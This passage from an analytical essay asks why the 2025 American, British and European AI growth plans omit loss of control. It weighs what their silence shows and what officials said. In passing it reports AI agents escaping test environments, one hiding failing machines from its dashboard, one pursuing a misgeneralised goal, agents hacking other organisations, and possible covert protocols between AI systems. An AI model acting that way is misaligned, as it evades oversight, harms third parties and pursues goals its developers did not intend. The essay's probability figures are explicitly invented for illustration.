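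Drafters who believed loss of control was a real risk may have had no reason to mention it in these strategies. A minister who takes nuclear accidents seriously can publish a plan for more power stations and leave reactor safety to the regulator. As a hypothetical example, drafters who believed in the risk might have a 30 percent chance of mentioning it in a plan for growth. Even if every other step in the inference were certain, an omission would then raise the probability that the drafters did not believe in the risk from an assumed 50 percent to only 59 percent.

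Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, makes the same point with archaeology. He compares the probability of finding nothing at a site where nobody lived with the probability of finding nothing where people did. A careful excavation might have an 80 percent chance of detecting a trace of habitation if one exists. Finding nothing is then about five times as likely at an empty site, even allowing for a few stray objects from elsewhere. If the chance of detection is only 10 percent, as it might be for a rare fossil, the ratio falls to 1.1 and finding nothing is almost no evidence of absence. A growth plan is probably closer to the second case, since it would be unlikely to mention loss of control even if the government were concerned about it.

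### A worked example

Disbelief is also only one possible reason for the omission. The drafters may have believed in the risk but avoided contested terms for it. They may have covered it under other headings, such as reliability and security, or the subject may have been outside the document's scope. The example below assumes that exactly one of these four reasons was the main one, and starts by giving each a 25 percent chance. All the probabilities are invented.

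| Main reason | At the start | Chance of silence | After the silence | Chance of a research item on control | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | 25% | 0.95 | 26% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Avoidance | 25% | 0.9 | 25% | 0.4 | 27% |
| Transfer | 25% | 0.85 | 24% | 0.8 | 52% |
| Out of scope | 25% | 0.9 | 25% | 0.2 | 14% |

The updated chance of each explanation is its starting chance times the chance of silence if that explanation were true, divided by the sum of these products for all four explanations. For disbelief, the product is 0.25 × 0.95, or 0.2375. The four products add up to 0.90, so the updated chance of disbelief is 0.2375 / 0.90, or about 26 percent, up from 25 percent. The silence barely changes the chances because a growth plan would probably omit the risk whichever explanation was true.

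If the plan also contains a research item on the control of AI systems, as the American one does, repeating the calculation lowers the probability that the drafters thought the risk imaginary to 7 percent and raises the probability that they moved it under another heading to 52 percent. Drafters who had moved the risk would be quite likely to include such an item, while drafters who thought it imaginary would have much less reason to. Most of the evidence about the drafters' reasons therefore comes from what they wrote rather than from what they omitted.

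The figure of 0.1 for disbelief may be too low. The White House justified the research on the grounds that the armed forces cannot make full use of systems they cannot predict, a reason that does not require believing in misalignment. If the figure is 0.4, the probability of disbelief ends at 24 percent, almost where it started, and transfer is still the most probable at just over 42 percent.

Archaeologists have a similar difficulty with a single potsherd from the wrong period, because erosion or later digging may have moved it. Wallach explains that such a find is weak evidence where displaced sherds are common. Similarly, a passage in a plan is evidence of concern only to the extent that drafters without that concern would have been unlikely to write it.

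An omission would be much stronger evidence in a research agenda on the dangers of advanced AI. If the AI Security Institute had published such an agenda without mentioning loss of control, the probability of that omission might be 0.95 under disbelief, 0.6 under avoidance, 0.5 under transfer and 0.05 under out of scope. With these numbers, which are also invented, the omission alone would raise the probability of disbelief from 25 to 45 percent.

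Clifford and the White House also do not say that people will always be able to switch AI systems off, although a government that wants investment would presumably like to say so. According to *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, people often stay silent because what they want their audience to believe conflicts with a constraint, such as the need to be accurate. In those cases, their silence suggests that they do not believe it themselves. The omission is therefore evidence that the drafters did not confidently dismiss the risk of losing control, but it is weak evidence because the idea of offering this reassurance may not have occurred to them. The Commission did offer some reassurance when it wrote that the AI Act ensures AI in Europe is safe.

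Readers who disagree about what belongs in a growth plan will also differ on how likely such a plan is to leave a subject out. Looking at what the governments asked for and what other governments put into similar documents helps more than rereading the three plans, which will not settle the disagreement.

### Was the subject out of scope?

The UK government published the terms of reference for Clifford's plan on 26 July 2024. They describe a roadmap for using AI to increase growth and productivity and bring "tangible benefits for UK citizens". Clifford had to consider how Britain could build a competitive AI industry, adopt AI across the economy, use it to improve people's dealings with the state, and strengthen the "enablers" of adoption, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and regulatory reform. The terms do not mention safety or risk.

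The terms of reference are good evidence for the out-of-scope explanation, because Clifford answered the question ministers had set him. But he also went beyond it, asking the government to expand the AI Safety Institute's research and writing that it must protect citizens from the most significant risks of AI. He could have added a clause there on what the institute was testing for. The terms of reference therefore explain why the plan has no chapter on loss of control better than why it doesn't mention the subject at all.

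Ministers also chose the scope, so it only partly explains the omission. They may have left safety out because they thought the institute and the promised legislation already covered it. Peter Kyle's remark in the foreword that Britain had already led on AI safety fits this reading. Alternatively, they may have thought the risk too remote to include, in which case disbelief in the risk would explain the scope.

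A strategy's limited scope is a plausible reason for omitting a risk if the drafters left out all the dangers of advanced AI, but much less plausible if they described several related ones.

The American plan leaves out loss of control, although it covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and backdoors in foreign models, and tells a federal body to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. Adding loss of control to that list would have taken only a few words. The plan's focus on rivals and attackers might explain the omission, since loss of control involves no adversary, but its introduction also promises to monitor unforeseen risks from AI itself.

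The omission is less revealing in Clifford's plan and the Commission's, since neither gives a specific example of harm that an advanced model might cause. The Commission could also rely on the AI Act, which already required developers of the most advanced models to manage systemic risks, and the Code of Practice was forthcoming. Officials who took loss of control very seriously could still have thought it pointless to repeat those duties in a plan about computing centres and skills.

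Existing law is a good reason for proposing no new rules on loss of control. But it does not explain why the Commission, which had forecast a leap towards AGI, left the part on the most advanced models out of its main-text summary of the AI Act.

### Other governments' growth plans

Britain's previous AI strategy shows that a strategy focused on economic growth can also address misalignment. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) opens with a "ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower", and its goals include more British discoveries and the greatest possible economic growth from AI. It also says that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It concedes that AGI may seem like science fiction, but says that concern about "non-human-aligned systems" is not confined to the fringes of the field.

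More than a year before the release of ChatGPT, they also separated "bad actors using AI" from risks "inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". The Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate the assessment of long-term risks, and ministers promised to work with defence officials and researchers to prevent catastrophic ones. Misalignment therefore gets the grade "named", and loss of control gets "served by a measure".

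The 2021 strategy shows that growth plans can mention such risks, but it is not a perfect comparison for Clifford's plan. Its sentence on non-aligned AGI appears under the governance of AI, one of the strategy's three pillars, and Clifford's remit included no such pillar. Britain also had no AI Safety Institute in 2021, so ministers had fewer other places to address the subject.

The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published on 5 November 2025, offer a comparison. The committee that wrote them, appointed by the IT ministry, wants wider adoption of AI, proposes tax rebates and subsidised computing power for small firms, and sees no need for a separate AI law at this stage. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

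The committee nevertheless lists "Loss of control over AI systems" as one of six categories of risk and devotes a short subsection to it. It recommends that people be able to review and override AI systems at critical decision points. Where systems act too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it suggests circuit breakers and automated checks. It also warns that advanced systems might "create covert protocols" with one another. Loss of control therefore counts as "named", and misalignment barely counts as "described" because of the warning about covert protocols. The subject fits more naturally in governance guidelines like these than in a plan for data centres, but the committee clearly did not think that naming the risk would undermine its case for growth.

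The same document also shows how an argument from silence can go wrong. In a ten-point overview near the beginning, the committee says that the risks of AI include malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. The overview leaves out only one of the committee's six risk categories, loss of control. A December summary by the Indian government's press office also omits loss of control from its examples of the risks (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Someone who read only the overview or the summary might conclude that the committee did not take loss of control seriously, but the committee explains how to reduce that risk about twenty pages after the overview.

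The Australian Government's *National AI Plan*, published in December 2025, is closer to the three strategies under examination. Its account of how the government will reduce harms relies mostly on existing law and does not name loss of control. The plan also announces an AI Safety Institute to study "upstream AI risks", meaning model capabilities and training methods that can create or worsen harm. This would help against both misalignment and loss of control, so the grade for each is "served by a measure".

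Andrew Charlton, a minister in the same government, has spoken much more directly. He told an AI safety forum in Sydney that the defining question is "whether humans remain in control of what AI does". In 2026 Shepparton News quoted him as saying that misalignment becomes "a public safety issue" when a system that screens welfare claims or manages a power grid pursues goals its designers did not give it. He may have changed his mind after the plan appeared, or he may have chosen his words for the audience, since people at a safety forum expect to hear about this subject.

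The Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (23 December 2025) aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", but also has a section called "Leading AI Governance". Clifford's narrower remit was therefore a choice that not every government made.

### Whose belief?

Even if an omission revealed a belief, it would be unclear whose belief it was. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the American plan, which covers the work of many agencies. One official might have proposed the research on control because they worried about misalignment, a second might have accepted it because the Pentagon wants dependable systems, and a third might never have read it. The text does not reflect a single attitude to the risk, although each of these people may have had one.

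Omissions are even harder to interpret when a text needs clearance from several offices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five offices must approve a sentence about loss of control and that each has an independent 80 percent chance of approving it. The sentence survives only about a third of the time, even though each office would probably have kept it. An omission can therefore reflect the views of the most cautious or sceptical office and be weak evidence of what the others thought.

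Clifford's plan comes closest to having a single author, so what it omits is better evidence of his priorities than the American plan's omissions are of any one person's. Even so, officials supported him, and the terms of reference called for interviews across industry, academia, government, regulators and civil society.

Clifford's silence is poor evidence of what ministers believed. Milstead examines a similar Victorian argument, in which a scholar inferred that an early Christian writer did not know a fact because a later historian who had read him did not mention it. Both men would have had to notice the fact and record it, and both records would have had to survive, which makes six steps instead of three. If each step has a probability of 0.6, the silence barely shifts even odds. Inferring Keir Starmer's view from Clifford's omission likewise requires assuming that Starmer had told Clifford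 about any concern and that Clifford would have passed it on. Starmer wrote in the UK government's response that he was "happy to endorse" the plan, but he could have endorsed its fifty recommendations without considering what they left out.

Authorship of the European plan was the most widely shared. The Commission adopts its communications collectively, after its departments have commented on drafts, and the officials who supervise advanced models were preparing rules on loss of control while others were planning gigafactories. Attributing an omission from such a document to "disbelief" can only mean that the people who were able to keep the subject out did so because they thought the risk was not real, regardless of what their colleagues believed.

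## The case that the omission reflects disbelief in the risk

The people behind the three plans talked about the dangers of AI in speeches, interviews and posts, and these statements are better evidence of their beliefs than an omission from a plan. None of the officials quoted below said that loss of control was impossible, but several in Washington said that worrying about AI's dangers was doing the country too much harm.

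### Three positions that critics call denial

An official may think that no AI system will escape human direction in the way some researchers fear. Another may think loss of control is possible, but so unlikely or so distant that it can wait. A third may think the risk is real, and perhaps even near, but outweighed by the danger of falling behind other countries.

Each belief should produce a different plan. Drafters who thought the risk unreal would not propose measures that make sense only if it is real, such as a compulsory off-switch, and they might reassure readers that AI is just a tool. They could still fund interpretability research to make products more dependable. Drafters who thought the risk remote would probably make some inexpensive preparations, such as research and monitoring, and promise to revisit the question if AI became more capable. Drafters who thought other concerns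 outweighed the risk would keep the precautions that put little burden on developers, drop those that slow them down, and write a good deal about rivals.

It is hard to tell from a single document whether an official thinks the risk is remote or thinks it is outweighed by other concerns, because both views favour measures that require little sacrifice. The views differ more in what would change the official's mind. An official who thinks the risk is remote should take notice when a model shows a dangerous new ability, while one who thinks it is outweighed will first want to know whether China would slow down too.

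### What American officials said

Vice President JD Vance previewed the administration's approach at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, five months before the American plan appeared. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said such conferences were often "too risk averse" and promised an action plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025) but by building power plants and chip factories.

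Vance also said that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Hodges (2025) highlighted this qualification in an approving commentary, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. These statements are about priorities, and an official with any of the three beliefs could make them.

In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. His answer comes very close to the position that competition with China outweighs the risk.

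David Sacks, one of the plan's three listed authors, discussed the risk in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, an All-In Podcast episode recorded around the end of May 2025. He said that a possible superintelligence "that grows beyond our control" and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about". He then said that people were hyping such concerns to a level for which there was "simply no evidence", and that their political agenda was global control of AI. He was partly right about the evidence. Existing systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, as Bengio and colleagues later confirmed, but misalignment had already appeared in experiments and in products.

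On 9 August, less than three weeks after the plan came out, Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that competition had made the fear of one dominant model look far-fetched. Roytburg's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) reports that by November he was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The podcast makes it hard to argue that Sacks thought the whole subject imaginary, although the August and November remarks alone would give that impression.

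Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, who also co-wrote the plan, complained mostly about his predecessors. *Trump’s tech and science policy chief* (Mathews, 2025) reports that in April 2025 he accused the Biden administration of leading with a "spirit of fear". The day after the plan's release, he told a technology trade association that the standards agency NIST had "lost our way" when it began running "x-risk evals", or tests for dangers to humanity as a whole. The FedScoop news report *Kratsios* adds that he wanted the agency to return to measurement science and leave most evaluations to industry.

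He went further on 30 July at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he called the previous administration "manically obsessed with existential risk" (CSIS transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He said his own administration treated that risk as "one important point within the action plan", but "not front and center". He also called the work on it critically important.

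By "existential risk" Kratsios apparently meant weapons, which is misuse, so this remark may not be an admission that loss of control is a real but outweighed risk. The interviewer had asked about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and Kratsios illustrated his answer with biologists who question a model to see whether it will reveal anything dangerous. Later in the conversation he tried to list what people had meant by AI "safety" under Biden. He named diversity policies and weapons, then added "who knows what it could be?" without mentioning loss of control. He may have thought that risk unreal, or he may not have given it much thought.

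### The drafter who expects superintelligence

Dean Ball spent five months in the White House and was the plan's main staff writer. In September 2025, after leaving, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He meant a system robustly better than people at all cognitive work, though he doubts that its abilities in the physical world would be unlimited.

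He believed in superintelligence, but the plan he drafted does not contain the word. Inferring disbelief from the omission would have been badly wrong in this case, which is one of the few where the inference can be checked.

Ball is more sceptical about loss of control. He puts the odds of a model going rogue and deciding to harm people "quite low", though not zero, and thinks somebody would probably have to build such a system on purpose. His darker forecasts are about an economy in which AI does nearly all the mental work, a few owners collect rents, and everybody else has little to do except look after one another. This is closer to the "passive" loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set aside.

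He also explained why he keeps beliefs like these out of policy. He will bet on his view of the future in financial markets, but he said that being 60 or 70 percent confident is not enough to recommend rules that affect many people. Rules are hard to undo, and he fears that early ones would lock the country into a bad arrangement. His example was continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills after its release, because legislators in 2025 would have had to guess how developers would achieve it. Developers might give models a much larger working memory, which would change little for regulators, or they might build models that rewrite their own weights as they go, which would bring "a whole different set of risks".

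Ball also expects that if the government created an office to supervise the leading AI companies, teachers' unions and groups from other professions would try to use it to protect jobs. He would rather the government charter several private auditing bodies and occasionally audit them. He also supports laws that require companies to publish how they test for severe risks.

He does change his mind when the technology changes. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A year later he supported its milder successor, SB 53, partly because o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, had convinced him that superhuman coding and mathematics were not far off. Someone who had thought the risk remote ought to respond to new evidence in this way. But his main objection to early rules is that governments don't yet know enough to write good ones, and a person could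 hold that view while thinking the danger is large and close.

Ball's views may not have been the government's. He worked for Kratsios and Sacks, whom the American Institute of Physics names as the plan's co-authors in its policy news. He said he had tried to "thread the needle" between the technology optimists in the president's coalition and its populists, many of whom distrust AI. A staff writer can add a modest item that nobody objects to, but he cannot keep one that his superiors dislike. His beliefs therefore explain what the plan contains better than what it lacks. Ignorance does not explain the omission, however, because at least one person who worked on the text knew the arguments about loss of control in detail.

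Ball himself said the plan had probably missed the safety of children who use chatbots, but few people would conclude from that omission that the White House doubts chatbots can harm children.

### The best argument for leaving the risk out

Sacks's August post, which the economics blog post Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in full, and Ball's interview together supply a respectable argument for saying nothing about loss of control in 2025:

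1. A catastrophic loss of control would require one AI system to pull far ahead of all the others.
2. No system is pulling ahead.
3. AI systems do not set their own objectives.
4. Even a system that wanted power would do better by trading than by fighting, and would need decades to get a grip on the physical world.
5. A government that acts before it understands a risk will make bad rules that last.

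Sacks took his idea of a runaway leader from people who predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the best model improves itself until it leaves its rivals "in the dust". If several models stay roughly level, he expects them to balance one another. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, is far more worried than Sacks but still thought something like such a balance might work if well-behaved models had more computing power than the rogue one. Ball doubted it, because extra computing power is little defence against a system that releases a new virus.

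A more basic problem with the premise is that control can be lost without a take-off, at least in milder cases. The agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 belonged to two fiercely competing companies. Companies that train their models in similar ways may also produce models with similar faults, in which case rivals would be poor safeguards.

Sacks was right that the leading models in August 2025 were close together and kept overtaking one another. He also wrote that the situation "could change". Models can stay close together even while all of them improve faster and faster. The feedback that worries people would begin in earnest only once AI did most AI research, so its absence before then is weak evidence against it. Ball expects such automation to speed up progress within limits, because computing power will remain scarce, models still lack big research ideas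 that take months to pursue, and each approach eventually yields less. He admits to "a pretty high degree of uncertainty" about what would follow full automation.

Sacks's remark that models are "still at zero" in setting their own objectives is the weakest part of the argument. Misalignment can occur without a machine spontaneously deciding to hate people, which is the scenario his remark would count against. The company's developers set the target for the agent that hid failing machines from its dashboard, and the researchers set the task for the agent that ran to the coin's old position. Both agents went wrong while pursuing goals their training had given them.

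Ball's more interesting argument is that an AI seeking power would try to create a great deal of economic value. He thinks that more intelligent beings tend to look for deals that benefit both sides, and he said that "the most successful conquerors of the modern era are business enterprises, not countries". He conceded that people would find it very hard to tell such a world apart from one in which developers had solved the alignment problem. That concession damages his argument, because people in that position would struggle to notice if they had lost control.

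Wiblin asked what would happen if governments gave AI most of the decisions in their armed forces in order to keep up with rivals. A system in that position could stage a coup without any uprising. Ball answered that, in his experience, his government struggled to get the military to use AI at all, and that some nuclear submarines now in service will not retire until the 2050s. He thought no democratic leader would have a reason to give AI that many decisions. He may well be right about weapons. Yet the plan he drafted requires the Defense Department to make successful automation permanent as quickly as practicable, if only for individual workflows, and the AI agents of 2026 hacked other organisations without needing any control over physical systems.

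The sceptics' strongest point is the danger of acting too early. Ball thinks that a government seriously trying to prevent rogue AI would have to monitor all the world's computing power and license its buyers, much as governments do with uranium. Wiblin, who puts the risk at around 10 percent, replied that a government could reduce it much more cheaply through research, openness requirements for companies and automated monitoring of AI agents. He also argued that a country that starts early can test its rules and correct them, while one that waits until the danger is visible may not have time to put rules in place. He thinks the situation will never become clear, because the technology will keep changing.

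The two men did not settle this, and reasonable people can side with either. But even if Ball is entirely right, it follows only that governments should not yet impose heavy rules. A plan can say that people might lose control of future AI systems without imposing any rules. India's committee, for example, named the risk while advising against a separate AI law. The sceptics' argument therefore justifies leaving regulation out of the plans much better than it justifies leaving out any mention of the risk.

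### Clifford, Kyle and von der Leyen

Matt Clifford had spoken about catastrophic risk well before he wrote the British plan. In June 2023, while advising Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, he told the broadcaster TalkTV that within about two years AI could be powerful enough to help kill many people, through cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also warned that creating AI more intelligent than humans without knowing how to control it would bring all sorts of risks, and said that policymakers should make the subject a priority. He then helped organise the Bletchley summit.

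He would have had to change his mind sharply to regard loss of control as unreal eighteen months later, and his support for the AI Safety Institute suggests he did not. He could have come to think the risk more remote. He could also have decided that Britain's economic weakness was more urgent, which would fit his "asymmetric bet".

There is less evidence of Peter Kyle's views. In November 2024, two months before he published Clifford's plan, he said that the government would turn companies' voluntary agreements on testing frontier models into law. His department's response to the plan then promised protection from "critical risks" of the next generation of models. A minister who thought that advanced AI posed no special danger would be unlikely to make either promise. But neither statement specifies the danger, so Kyle may have been thinking of weapons and cyberattacks.

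Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went furthest of anyone discussed here. In her State of the Union address in September 2023, she quoted with approval a statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not say how AI would cause extinction, so quoting it did not endorse any particular account of loss of control. Still, she also said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, so she is unlikely to have thought the danger of advanced AI imaginary or far away.

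The order of events also suggests that disbelief does not explain the omission from the European plan. Von der Leyen's 2025 forecast gave her no reason to worry less than she had in 2023. If her beliefs had determined what the Commission wrote about risk, the plan should have said at least as much about it as her 2023 speech did. It said less, probably for another reason, and the obvious candidate is that the EU had passed the AI Act in between.

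### Did anyone change position in 2026?

American officials' later statements were consistent with their earlier ones. In January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). In August he was still opposing proposals for regulation, and accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) objected in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

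Kratsios's view also seems not to have changed. MindStudio's *The White House's Real AI Fears*, a software company's summary of a conversation with him in 2026, lists cyberattacks as his main concern and biological weapons as his next, and describes the second as overblown so far. It does not mention loss of control. The account is second-hand but matches what he said in 2025.

Statements by the Cabinet Office and Andy Burnham in the autumn of 2026 show that Britain's language had changed. But the ministers had changed too, so the new wording does not show what Kyle or Clifford had come to think. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that October do not show a shift in von der Leyen's views either, because officials were applying a law that legislators had passed two years earlier.

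### A verdict for each plan

The table rates how well each belief explains the omission, given what officials said and what the plans contain.

| Plan | The risk is unreal | Real but remote | Real but outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Weak | Moderate | Fairly strong |
| United Kingdom | Very weak | Weak | Possible |
| European Union | Very weak | Very weak | Weak |

The American plan best fits the view that the risk is outweighed by other concerns. It repeatedly describes AI development as a race, keeps research and testing that place little burden on developers, and removes rules that might slow them down. Vance's answer about a pause and Sacks's warning about pessimism were both based on the consequences of losing to China. This view is not rated higher because the officials were mostly weighing caution in general, and only Vance was asked directly about AI getting out of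 control. The view that the risk is remote has some support from Ball's low odds and the plan's promise to monitor unforeseen risks. Its rating is not lower because Kratsios may have thought the risk was not real.

For Britain, the best evidence is what Clifford said in 2023, which nearly rules out the idea that he thought loss of control impossible. He may have thought that the benefits of growth outweighed the risk, since he plainly considered underinvestment the greater danger. But if he had weighed loss of control against growth and chosen growth, he could easily have said so in his passage on the asymmetric bet, where he discussed only the chance that progress might slow.

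Disbelief of any kind explains the European plan less well than the American or British one. The plan's most senior sponsor had spoken publicly about extinction and expected human-level AI within a year or so. The Commission's wish to simplify compliance for companies gives a little support to the view that officials believed the risk was real but not worth the cost of addressing. But the Commission kept the duties on the most advanced models, which officials with that view would have had good reason to attack first.

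## The case that contested terms were deliberately avoided

An official who believes in a risk may still avoid naming it in a document. Someone drafting a plan for President Trump in the spring of 2025 might have wanted research on loss of control but written "interpretability, control, and robustness" because they expected the phrase "AI safety" to annoy colleagues. If that happened, the omission matters less than it seems, because the research could go ahead under another label.

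The claim that contested terms were deliberately avoided is true only if the drafters accepted the concern about misalignment and loss of control, judged the usual words for it politically risky, and chose other words for that reason. Supporting evidence would include an early draft containing the missing terms, testimony from someone involved, a written instruction, or a pattern in which a term is replaced but the work continues as before. It would count against the claim if the same drafters freely used equally contested words, if the same officials used the missing terms elsewhere at the time, or if the terms remained absent after they had become politically safe to use.

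### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a written statement ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he said the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit" and the priorities it had always had, which were serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding "what counts as bias and discrimination". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute".

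On this account, the objection to "safety" was that it covered too much to be clear. Politics may also have played a part. Kyle made the announcement three days after Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Kyle's assurances about free speech and bias also answered complaints that the Trump administration was making at the time.

Kyle's department, DSIT (2025), called the renaming a "reset" in its press release, but Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" (quoted in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*). He added a team on criminal misuse. If the rest of the work stayed the same, the change was mostly to the name, as we would expect if the government was deliberately avoiding contested terms.

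But the statement and the letter both end with a passage that is hard to reconcile with avoidance. Citing the 2025 edition of Bengio's international report, Kyle wrote that risks might come from malicious users and also, without human direction, "from the models themselves", and that "we cannot afford to ignore them". The passage gets a slightly generous grade of "described" for loss of control, and "absent" for misalignment because Kyle does not mention a model's goals. A minister who wanted to keep this subject quiet would hardly have raised it in the letter explaining the new name. He may well have wanted to avoid the word "safety", but apparently not the idea that people could lose control of AI. Less than three months later, the renamed institute published its research agenda, which names both risks.

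On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's combative *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign systems, and help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Its national security tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

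The word "demonstrable" counts against the theory that officials deliberately avoided contested terms. In June 2025 loss of control was probably the best-known AI risk that nobody could yet demonstrate, so requiring risks to be demonstrable tended to exclude it. An official who accepted the concern and disliked only its name would have had no reason to add that condition, but one who thought the risk too remote to test for might have.

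Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece excerpted by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk to speed and competitiveness, and wrote that "language is never neutral" in governing AI. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao may be right about Lutnick, who ordered the renaming, and MacKenzie about CAISI's staff. The staff went on to write about models that cheat on tests, and in January 2026 about misaligned objectives, so part of the old work clearly survived. But the renaming counts as avoidance only if Lutnick shared their concern, and he gave no sign that he did.

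### The reported instruction at NIST

WIRED reported in March 2025 that the standards agency NIST had told its research partners to drop terms such as "AI safety". Such an instruction is close to the best evidence there could be that contested terms were deliberately avoided. The report also fits other journalists' findings. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote in April that the president's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, and that this raised questions about how NIST would study powerful systems.

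In 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, through which companies and universities work with the agency, and called it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as part of a continuing shift under President Trump. NIST explained the new name by the group's broader goals, including measurement, standards, security and "economically beneficial adoption". Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, according to the NIST announcement. However, the agency also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

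Parts of the American government therefore quite likely avoided the phrase "AI safety" in 2025. This is only indirect evidence about the AI Action Plan, because NIST's instruction went to outside researchers and the plan came from the White House. The instruction also seems to have been part of a campaign against work on bias, which many people had classed as "safety" during the Biden years. Officials who remove a word because they reject the work it describes are suppressing the concern, so they don't fit the claim that officials shared the concern but avoided the term.

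The White House was open about which terms it disliked. WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reports that the White House planned to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, climate change and misinformation from federal AI safety guidelines. None of those terms concerns loss of control. On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed an order against chatbots with partisan bias. The order describes diversity policies and similar ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI". So the White House had no general objection to alarming language about AI and used it when officials were alarmed.

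### Who could have changed the American wording

Dean Ball, the plan's main staff writer, described the drafting in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with the newsletter Statecraft a few weeks after he left the government. He said that his office "held the pen" and that he held it personally for most of the process. Agencies sent back requests to change the wording, and when two of them wanted different things, he decided.

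Ball had also limited what each agency could object to. An agency received only the items that concerned it, each with its opening paragraph and full list of recommended actions, and had to approve only the actions relevant to its own work. Ball compared this to 20 or perhaps 40 simultaneous negotiations. The Commerce Department saw nearly the whole plan because the plan mentions it so often. Offices inside the White House had the full text for about a month, but the agencies got it only at the last minute. Ball had wanted to stop career staff from commenting on every part of the strategy and to make leaks less likely.

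This leaves only officials at the few bodies involved in the research item, Ball's colleagues in the White House, and Ball himself as people who could have removed a sentence about loss of control from it. Ball said the text was about 75 percent the same as the final version by late April, and he spent the next two and a half months working through it with the agencies. Someone could have cut such a sentence in that period. The simpler possibility is that Ball never wrote one, since he thinks a model is quite unlikely to go rogue.

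One wording change almost certainly came after April, because CAISI still had "Safety" in its name then. Lutnick's decision to rename it forced the change, regardless of what Ball would have preferred.

In 85 minutes, Ball did not mention a forbidden word or any argument over how to refer to AGI or loss of control. He spoke frankly about other sensitive matters, saying that the "deep state is totally real", but withheld details of the loyalty questions that the White House asks recruits. He also said that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, affects what federal employees say. People who know that every email is a record are unlikely to write down that a phrase is politically awkward. The lack of a written instruction to the plan's drafters is therefore weak evidence against deliberate avoidance of contested terms.

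Ball expected critics to attack the plan for giving risks too much attention, for giving them far too little, and for focusing on the wrong ones. A drafter who expects criticism from all sides has less reason to avoid a phrase than one who fears it from only one side.

The best support for the claim comes near the end of the interview. Ball said that much of what people worried about AI care about comes down to "values, alignment, control", and to keeping humans in control of AI. He had seen prominent Republicans think about these issues in ways "isomorphic" to those of AI safety people, with the same structure of reasoning even if the language differs. He also advised people with policy ideas to look for things that get different groups "rowing in the same direction". A drafter who believed this had good reason to write "control", which his party liked, and to leave out "AI safety", which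 it associated with the Biden administration. The heading of the research item looks like the result of such a choice.

By the same reasoning, though, Ball could have added a sentence about keeping people in control of AI systems, which by his own account Republicans would have welcomed. His remarks explain why the plan omits a word much better than why it omits the idea of human control.

### The British and European plans

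Clifford's plan uses "safety" 14 times, so he was not avoiding that word. He also published it in the last week of the Biden presidency, a month before Vance's speech and the renaming.

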